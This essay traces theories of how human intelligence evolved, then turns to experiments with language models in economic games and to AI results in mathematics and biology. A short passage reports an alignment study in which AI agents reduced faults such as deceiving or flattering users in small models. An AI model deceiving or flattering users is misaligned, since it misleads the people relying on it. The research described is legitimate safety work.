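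The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises "shared intentionality", the ability of two or more people to pursue a goal together, knowing that they are doing so and understanding each other's part in it. Two people carrying a table through a doorway do this without thinking. Chimpanzees sometimes hunt monkeys in groups, but Tomasello thinks each is mainly trying to catch the monkey for itself. In 2007 he, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from a demonstration and understanding signals. He thinks language and teaching grew out of joint activities.

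The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy attributes human infants' strong interest in other people to the way our ancestors shared childcare. Newborn chimpanzees cling to their mothers, who rarely let anyone else hold them. Human mothers in traditional societies get help from relatives and friends, and infants among the Aka hunter-gatherers of Central Africa have six attachment figures on average. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) argue that our ancestors could not have raised such slow-growing children unless others helped to feed them. An infant who depended on several people, none of them certain to help, had to notice what each one liked and win them over. The infants who did this best were the most likely to survive, so over many generations people became better at working out what others think and feel, and more eager to please them.

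Hrdy and Burkart call this reconstruction "inevitably speculative". Their best comparison is with marmosets, small monkeys that also carry and feed each other's young. Young marmosets babble, which attracts adults, and the adults are unusually tolerant and helpful. But marmosets have small brains and do nothing like science, so shared child care alone isn't enough to produce it. Hrdy and Burkart reply that shared care would have had much larger effects on an ape that was already clever.

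Joseph Henrich, another anthropologist, considers shared information most important. People copy each other accurately, so improvements accumulate over generations, and a group can know far more than any member could have discovered alone. In Bakshi's summary, the unit of adaptive intelligence is this "collective brain" rather than the individual mind. Henrich's examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but lacked the local knowledge to prepare it safely.

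### Helpless babies and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, suggest that caring for babies led to runaway growth in human intelligence. If adults have big brains, their babies must be born early, before their heads grow too large for a safe birth. Babies born early are more helpless and take longer to grow up, so they need cleverer parents to keep them alive. Cleverer parents have bigger brains, so their own babies must be born earlier still.

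Piantadosi and Kidd express the two dangers, birth and childhood, as two probabilities:

$$P(\text{survives birth}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V-g)}}, \qquad P(\text{survives childhood}) = e^{-\gamma M/I}.$$

Here $g$ is the radius of the baby's head at birth and $V$ is a limit of 5.48 cm, a typical radius for a human newborn. A baby whose head is at the limit has a 50% chance of surviving birth. The chance rises to 73% if the radius is 1 cm smaller and falls to 27% if it is 1 cm larger.

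In the other formula, $M$ is the number of months from birth to maturity, $I$ is the parents' intelligence in arbitrary units, and $\gamma$ sets how dangerous childhood is. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a child who takes 10 months to mature has a 37% chance of surviving if its parents' intelligence is 4, and a 61% chance if it is 8. But if the child takes 20 months to mature, even the cleverer parents are back to 37%. (The months are those of a simplified model, which counts a child as mature when its head is almost fully grown.)

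Late birth is dangerous because the baby's head is larger, and early birth is dangerous because childhood lasts longer. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations to see how evolution would balance these dangers. Populations that began with late births tended to evolve smaller brains and even later births. A runaway process towards very big brains and very helpless babies occurred only where brains were already large and births early enough. The simulation shows that such a process is possible, but it doesn't explain how our ancestors reached the starting point. Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that changes in the environment may have pushed them there.

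They tested the theory on 23 genera of non-human primates. They used the age of weaning to measure how helpless the infants were, and took intelligence scores from an earlier analysis that combined many laboratory tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.62, which means that in about four out of five pairs of genera, the one that weans later also has the higher intelligence score. The relationship remained when they allowed for common ancestry, and brain size added little to the prediction once they had taken weaning age into account.

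This is a strong correlation, but another theory predicts it too. Brains use a lot of energy, and young animals are bad at finding food. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) argue that large brains could evolve only where parents fed their young for long enough to supply the energy for the brain's growth. Late weaning would then go with intelligence even if birth were easy. Evidence from birds supports this argument. Species whose chicks hatch helpless and are fed by their parents have larger adult brains for their size than species whose chicks feed themselves, even though birds lay eggs and so don't have to deliver large-brained young through a pelvis. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that care and intelligence go together in birds, but they think live birth matters only for the runaway process, which would explain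 why human-level intelligence evolved in a mammal.

Scientists also disagree about whether human babies are born early. According to *Take it to the limit*, a newborn human's brain is only 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. But Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, drew on a comparison of 271 steps in brain development across 18 mammals and concluded that the brains of human newborns are not especially immature. These findings can both be right, because a brain can have most of its basic wiring in place and still have much growing to do. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* adds that human newborns look helpless compared with other primates, but less clearly so compared with mammals in general. If babies are helpless for some reason other than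 early birth, one step in the runaway process fails. Piantadosi and Kidd ask readers to treat their theory as tentative.

### Time to explore

Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven. Even in foraging societies, human children cannot support themselves until they are at least 15. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that this long dependence is useful because it gives children time to explore.

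Alison Gopnik thinks people search wildly in childhood and do more focused work in adulthood, a pattern she compares to a computer search method called simulated annealing. A program that makes only small improvements can get stuck on a solution that is better than all similar ones but far from the best. Simulated annealing is one remedy: the program makes large random changes at first and smaller ones later. Children's failures matter less because adults feed them. In the interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), she adds that protective care lets people turn out more differently from each other, as a sheltered garden supports a wider variety of plants.

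*Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* provides some direct evidence for this view. Children played a game in which they could choose the option that would give them more information. Those who reported more unpredictable childhoods chose it less often, both in the original study and in a replication, each with about 80 children. Gopnik would expect this result, but unpredictable homes differ from others in many ways, and the study could not show which of these differences mattered.

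### What a machine would need

Even if all these theories are true, they explain only how one species became intelligent, and machines might not need a similar history. Such a need is least plausible in the case of Piantadosi and Kidd's theory, which explains the evolution of big brains by the difficulty of getting a baby's head through the pelvis. Engineers build large networks for other reasons, and birth doesn't limit a network's size.

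On Gopnik's theory, anything that starts out ignorant has to make mistakes, so it needs a period in which mistakes do little harm. A language model has such a period during training, when it makes an enormous number of wrong predictions without hurting anyone and the developer pays for the electricity. Cusack and colleagues propose that helpless infants are doing something like a model's early training, in which it learns general patterns before it has any particular task to do.

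They also estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than such models. Perhaps evolution gave babies a head start, or perhaps people are easier to learn from than text. Learning that requires huge amounts of data is little use when there isn't much, such as when a new employee has to pick up a job by watching a colleague for a week.

The requirement in Henrich's theory is the hardest for a machine to avoid. No person could work out arithmetic, farming and antibiotics alone in one lifetime, and it is hard to see how a machine could without a great deal of help or time. So human-level knowledge probably has to be inherited from others, but language models have inherited some in the form of text. Gopnik regards them as a way of getting information from other people, like a library.

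Text preserves some kinds of sharing better than others. It preserves a baker's recipe very well, but much less of the tacit knowledge that lets two bakers work around each other in a small kitchen. If machines have missed something by not growing up among people, they are more likely to lack skill at pursuing shared goals than to lack knowledge.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that AI depends on human input and correction but does not help sustain the community that provides them, and takes no part in the cultural processes that shaped human intelligence. The material AI learns from is also skewed, since about 80% of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. If developers train models on text that other models generated, errors may build up.

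Depending on others is not a sign of low intelligence. A scholar who reads all her life and publishes nothing depends on other people's work, and every child learns a language that it did nothing to create. Machines also contribute something, since people now use a great deal of software that AI agents wrote. If people stopped writing, experimenting and checking each other's work, machines might keep knowledge growing, or it might slowly decay. Nobody has tried this, and the result would show whether machines could replace the whole human community, which is a much higher standard than matching one person.

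Rodriguez Louro and Rodger want to compare AI with humanity as a collective, but no individual human would pass that test either. Dietrich and colleagues point out that people almost always solve problems with help, whether from a colleague or a shopping list. A fair comparison would allow both the person and the machine their usual help.

### Why free-riding pays

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems do not cooperate. Economists study people's willingness to share by having them play games for money, and researchers now give the same games to language models. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone.

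Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a version with four players. Each can keep some points or put them into a common pot. The organisers double the pot and divide it equally among all four, including any who put nothing in. If everyone starts with 100 points, one player's result looks like this:

| The player's choice | The other three contribute | The other three keep their points |
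|---|---|---|
| Contribute 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Keep 100 | 250 | 100 |

When all four contribute, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and each gets 200. If one of them keeps her points, the pot is only 300, which becomes 600. She gets 150 from it and still has her own 100, so she ends with 250, while the others get 150 each. In general, a player who contributes $c_i$ ends with

$$100 - c_i + \frac{2}{4}\sum_j c_j .$$

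Each point a player puts in gives the group two points but returns only half a point to that player. So she is 50 points better off if she keeps her 100, whatever the others do. But if all four keep their points, they end with 100 each, when they could have had 200 each by putting everything in.

### How language models play

In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices in a range of games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4 mostly behaved like a person, and where it differed, it was usually more generous and cooperative. But in 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues found that when GPT-4 played the same game repeatedly, it never cooperated again with a partner that had failed to cooperate once. It also did badly when the two players had to take turns accepting each other's preferred outcome.

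Li and Shirado then asked whether reasoning makes models more or less generous. They compared models that answer at once with models from the same developers that reason first, and ran each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model contributed in a single round of the public goods game and how much it gave away on average in the dictator game.

| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Contributed to the pot | Share given as dictator |
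|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

People give about 28% on average in the dictator game, so the reasoning models were less generous than the other models but closer to the human average. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break its decision into 15 steps, it contributed only 33% of the time. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its self-interest, which may have pushed it towards keeping the points.

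When a game lasts only one round, keeping the points is the best move, so choosing it is hardly a failure of intelligence. Repeated play is a better test. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four players using o1, which reasons more carefully, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than their partners by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

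Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average for people is about 37%, but that figure comes from games played once, whereas Affonso's models usually played several rounds.

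The best predictor of how much a model cooperated was the company that made it, ahead of the model's size, generation or ability to reason. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, while that of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% to under 2%. The models differed little in coordination and strategic depth, so machines of similar strategic skill can cooperate a lot or hardly at all, apparently depending on how their developers trained them.

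Training could make a model generous without making it care about the other player, because the people who rate models' answers like fairness. A model also gives up nothing by being fair. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks the model to divide $100 and reply with a number, but there is no $100 and the model could not spend it if there were. Two other versions of the prompt differ only in whether they describe the model as "generous" or "selfish". A model may treat even the plain version as a request to play the role of a decent person.

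Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that language models' cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas can change easily. Describing two of the models as self-interested eliminated their cooperation, and reversing the order of the two choices cut another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These were small models that anyone can download, and larger ones may be more consistent, but a real preference for cooperating shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

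Familiarity with published experiments could also explain some results. Language models were probably trained on many descriptions of these games and how people usually play them. In public goods games, people typically start by contributing about half their points, then give less as they see others free-riding, ending at about 15%. Of the 11 models that Bin Tareaf could compare, eight started close to the human level, but none ended close to it. Seven contributed more in the tenth round than in the first, and only one clearly declined. The models may have learned the usual opening contribution without learning to respond to free-riding as people do, or they may simply have treated half as a fair contribution.

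A test with altered payoffs gives better evidence that models rely on memory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which makes it sensible to refuse anything lower. Only one of the 12 models switched from refusing to accepting at the right point, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, roughly as people do under the usual rules. A third model accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. So at least one model seems to have followed the familiar result instead of the new payoffs, and others failed in ways that memory doesn't explain.

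Bin Tareaf also tested whether groups of 24 copies of a model could agree on a name from a list of ten. Groups of people always manage this. Ten of the 12 models did too, but partly because the copies already tended to prefer the same names. When each copy saw the list in a different order, most models still reached agreement but took roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long. Copies of a model have so much in common that they can agree with much less negotiation than people need.

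Even if models learned to cooperate by pleasing people, they might have a lasting disposition to cooperate. Hrdy and Burkart think human infants also began by pleasing their carers, and came to adopt their carers' preferences as their own. One way to look for such a disposition is to see whether a model still cooperates when its partner can no longer retaliate, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Only 10% to 20% of people cooperate in that round. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may just not have applied the reasoning that favours defection. Affonso's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

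Even a perfect record in such games would be little evidence that a machine could care for a child. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care does not fit theories that treat cooperation as a kind of contract. A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed a baby doesn't expect the baby to return the favor. To test for that kind of sharing, researchers would have to give a machine a long task with a partner who needs a lot of help and can offer nothing in return.

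## Whether machines can innovate

People learn most of what they know from others, but somebody had to work it out first. Some people think language models can only pass on knowledge from the text they were trained on, and that anything really new will have to come from humans.

Innovation means producing something new that works. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) contrast it with imitation, which spreads knowledge without adding to it. They hold that a culture needs both, since without innovation there would be nothing to imitate.

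From the outside, useful imitation can look like innovation. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As the website Live in the Future recounts, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out within days that GPT-5 had only found solutions that people had already published.

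Novelty isn't enough either. A program that strings words together at random will produce sentences nobody has written before, but almost all of them will be worthless. Luck can produce something both new and useful, as when someone guesses the combination to a safe. But the guesser probably couldn't open a second safe, so repeated success on different problems is evidence of more than luck.

### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

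Boden, who argued that machines have no needs, also distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- **Combining familiar ideas.** Someone put wheels on a suitcase, although both had existed for a long time.
- **Exploring a space of ideas.** A composer who writes a new fugue keeps to the rules for fugues but finds a piece that nobody has heard before.
- **Changing the space.** In the nineteenth century, mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. Nobody could have found these by following Euclid's rules more cleverly.

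Machines have clearly done the first. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker version. The proof needed only hidden connections between old concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), though mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

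Machines also explore. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps revising the best ones, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. That is far too many successes to be luck. Still, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

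The search for unusual elliptic curves shows how far exploration can go and where it may stop. Elliptic curves are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to find all its solutions in fractions, apart from at most finitely many. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28, and nobody found one of at least 29 until 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and by November searchers using AI had found three of at least 32.

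One of the searchers estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the record curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks can rise without limit. One of the mathematicians involved thinks finding out will take a "genuine new idea", and a colleague sees no sign that any person or machine has one.

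The claim that machines can combine ideas and explore a space of ideas, but can't change the space, is hard to test because the difference between exploring and changing depends on how one describes the space. Giving up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines changed geometry as Euclid understood it. If the space is all possible sets of assumptions, giving up that one was just another step in exploring it. A critic who can choose the description afterwards can say that any machine's idea was already in the space, but would then have to say the same about people's ideas.

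### Teapots and blickets

In 2023 there was good experimental evidence for a much simpler claim, that language models could not innovate as well as small children. Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults practical problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, participants had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but wouldn't help; a plant pot, which would help; or a succulent, which was irrelevant. In another, they had to draw a circle without compasses, with a choice of a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove.

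A separate set of questions tested knowledge that people could have picked up from others, by asking which object went best with the usual tool. There the right answer was the lid or the ruler. Yiu and colleagues put the same questions to several language models, with these average results:

| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
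| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Language models | Almost as good as people | About 8% to 76%, depending on the model |

Choosing among three objects at random would give the right answer about a third of the time, so a model that scored 8% did worse than guessing. It must have systematically favored a wrong answer, probably the object that people most often mention alongside the missing tool. We would expect this from a system that had learned little more than which words go together.

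This explanation fits the best model less well. It scored about nine points below the children but 68 points above the worst model, and both were language models. So the failure depended more on how good the model was than on its being a language model. Choosing the teapot is also a modest kind of innovation. Yiu and colleagues had people choose from a list because children that young find it hard to build a new tool from scratch.

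They also tested DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from descriptions, in case the models had done poorly because they had only words to work with. It drew familiar tools in use quite well, but when the description mentioned an unusual tool, it could not show how the objects fitted together.

Other experiments were about discovering causes. Children played with a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some machines respond to a single block and others only to a combination. Knowing which sort it is helps a great deal, because if the machine needs two blocks, a block that does nothing by itself may still be a blicket and is worth trying again with another block. Four-year-olds experimented without prompting, found out how the machine worked and used the blickets to start it.

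The researchers then described the children's observations in words to models including OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models struggled. They had the same evidence as the children but had not chosen it, whereas a child who suspected the red block could test it next. So the comparison mixes two abilities, drawing conclusions from evidence and deciding what evidence to collect.

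All these models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Testing a current model on the same questions would not settle the matter, because the answers have been in print since 2023. Some of the original models' responses already cited the researchers' earlier papers on blickets. A fair repeat of the test would need new objects and a machine whose workings nobody has described in print.

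### Libraries that find things out

Yiu and colleagues think it is a mistake to regard language models as agents, even unintelligent ones. They regard a language model as a "cultural technology" that, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, gives people access to what others have found out. On this view, asking whether a language model is cleverer than a four-year-old makes no more sense than asking whether a library is. In 2025 Gopnik restated this view with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, even though the market is not a person.

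The reason to expect such a technology not to innovate is that passing on knowledge and seeking the truth are different processes. People can pass on a belief faithfully without knowing whether it is true, but to find out something new they must be able to discover that they are wrong, which takes outside evidence. A child who puts the wrong block on the machine gets that evidence when the machine stays silent, whereas a model that learns only to predict text is corrected only when it fails to predict what people wrote.

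This is a good account of how language models start out, but developers no longer stop there. A model can now run the code it writes, and it can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checker rejects a false step however many people believe it, which provides a kind of correction that text alone does not. Yiu and colleagues wondered what systems that explored actively might be able to do, and the full title of their paper allows for change by referring to what models "cannot (yet)" do.

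Proof checkers give no information about physical objects such as coffee cups. If the key is outside evidence, we would expect machines to innovate first where they can easily test their ideas, and they have.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. For about 80 years, mathematicians generally believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "clever" and "elegant". Bloom, who had exposed the mistake of the previous October, signed a companion paper explaining the proof.

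In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply for a moment, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus on average over time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains that the AI proof covers every dimension and relies on a new differential equation that was not part of the problem.

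The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had caused a sensation the year before by proving it in three dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

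The models are least likely to have seen something like these proofs in their training when the experts were mistaken about what was true. In 2021 the mathematicians David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers in about $n \log n$ steps, and most specialists thought that no method could be faster. In October OpenAI released one that takes very slightly fewer steps. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other results released with it were at least supposed to be true, and "This one was not." A system that only repeated what people had written would have repeated that such a method was impossible.

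The new method can still count as an innovation even though it builds directly on the one from 2021. Harvey and van der Hoeven were also improving on earlier records, from 2007 and 1971, and Harvey considers their advance much smaller than the machine's.

### What was new in the Fourier transform result

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 computers have done this with a method that takes about $N \log N$ steps for $N$ samples. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the fastest possible method takes about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ steps. The proof applies to the standard theoretical model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available.

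Processing a million samples would take roughly 20 million steps by the old method and at best about 4.5 million by the new one. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, expects very little change in practice, because the model leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data. The result is interesting for its two main ideas.

The faster method starts from a simpler relative of the Fourier transform, which can be written as a long product of operations that each multiply by plus or minus one. The result depends on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. Coin tosses, with tails as minus signs, illustrate why there might be a shortcut. With 100 coins, the number of tails could be anything from 0 to 100, and a polynomial that gives the right sign in every case has to change sign 100 times, so it needs a term as high as $x^{100}$. But about 96% of the time the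 number is between 40 and 60, and a polynomial with no term above $x^{20}$ can get those 21 cases right. The likely range grows with the square root of the number of coins, so with 10,000 coins it is only about ten times as wide.

OpenAI's method arranges the signs so that a polynomial of this kind gives exactly the right result in almost every position. The few positions where it fails can be identified in advance, and the method repairs them separately.

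The other idea shows that no faster method is possible. A transform corresponds to a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and it is hard to say what makes one matrix harder to calculate with than another. Rank, the number of rows that can't be built from the other rows, is not enough, because a matrix that only shuffles the samples has the highest possible rank but takes no arithmetic. Counting the nonzero numbers is not enough either, because a matrix full of ones has no zeros, yet it only requires adding up the samples once and copying the total.

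The proof uses a measure called a "price", which combines rank and the number of non-zero entries. Maier explains that if a method had too few steps, one could split the Fourier grid into a part of low rank and a part with few non-zero entries. The price of the Fourier grid rules this out.

Since the 1970s, researchers had tried to prove that any explicit transform of this kind needs more than a fixed number of steps per sample, but had succeeded only by restricting the methods they considered, for example by banning large multipliers. The idea of a price comes from a companion paper, which uses it to answer an even better-known question. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps, and computer scientists had wondered since the 1960s how far they could reduce the exponent. The answer is $9/4$. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*,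 recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it would be 2. He had never expected that proving it was more than 2 would be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in his field.

A new measure that makes several old problems solvable looks more like a change to the space of ideas than a combination of familiar ideas. Specialists may still find that the measure is closer to earlier work than it seems, as they did with the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. But anyone who says that machines will never change the space of ideas now has to explain why this measure doesn't count as such a change.

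### A proof without an explanation

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. An unreleased version of Claude had failed at the same task in August. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and that every step was valid. Earlier this autumn, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

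The proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet what kind of creativity it took. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody knows which this proof contains, if either. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

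It is also unclear how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the two were closer earlier. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone than OpenAI's October and November results.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's result is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. They are right that mathematicians want to know more than whether a theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Readers who hoped to use the method on another problem have gained very little so far.

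But this point concerns what the proof gives people, not whether the machine produced something new that works. The many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands why. Opaque results can also become clearer, and a machine seems able to help explain them. Harvey couldn't follow the paper on multiplication, so he asked Claude to explain it, and after two weeks of questions he understood a small part. Claude appeared to take in the whole paper within minutes and answered detailed questions about it correctly.

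### The disputed enzyme

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the results. In biology someone has to look at living things, and the field's best-known claim of a discovery by a machine in 2026 is in dispute. In September Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system contains repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and people did all the laboratory work.

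Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his PhD research at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the team there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

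If Anthropic is right, Claude found the system independently but wasn't the first to do so. Boden usefully distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. The first kind is the one that matters for judging an ability, since a pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem unaided is as clever as if nobody had done it before. But if Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents may have done little more than search where someone had told them to look.

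No one yet knows what the enzymes do, so this is a discovery but not yet a useful one. It may become useful, as CRISPR did after starting as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA that scientists noticed before they understood it.

A similar quarrel was already under way in September when OpenAI announced its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method to solve a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Such a tip could help a great deal even if it contained no mathematics. Anyone who knows that a problem is ready to be solved, and roughly which approach to try, no longer has to make the hardest decision in research, which is what to spend the next few years on.

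### Choosing what to work on

Harvey writes that a machine can now do the part of mathematical research that involves solving hard problems "far better than any human". People had posed all the famous problems that machines solved in 2026, some more than a century earlier. Generations of mathematicians had also worked out what would follow from the answers, which established that the problems were worth solving.

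Two studies of AI safety research, both from August 2026, show the difference between solving a problem and choosing one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That is innovation by any reasonable standard, but the agents were given both the faults and the measurements that showed whether a method had worked.

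Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested judgement instead. They showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs (about 55). The researchers estimated that people would agree on 77% (about 71). Random guessing would match the experts on 46 pairs on average, and on 55 or more about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have had hardly any of the judgement the test was meant to measure. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

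These numbers are small and come from one field. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Before October, most of them would presumably have advised against looking for a faster way to multiply. A machine with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them sometimes, but that is no reason to think these models have better judgement.

Differences in feedback plausibly explain the gap. A computer can check a proof within hours, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the failures. But it may take ten years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have produced. Human researchers have the same difficulty, but they learn from supervisors, from gossip about which projects are failing, and from having spent a few years on unproductive work themselves, and little of this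 gets written down.

The proposals in *TASTE* were supposed to matter to people, and a machine can know about people's needs without having them, as with the stuffy classroom. This counts against a deeper explanation that someone who agrees with Boden might offer, that a machine can't tell what is worth doing because nothing matters to it. That explanation also implies that no amount of training would help, whereas better records of which projects succeeded should help if the trouble is slow feedback.

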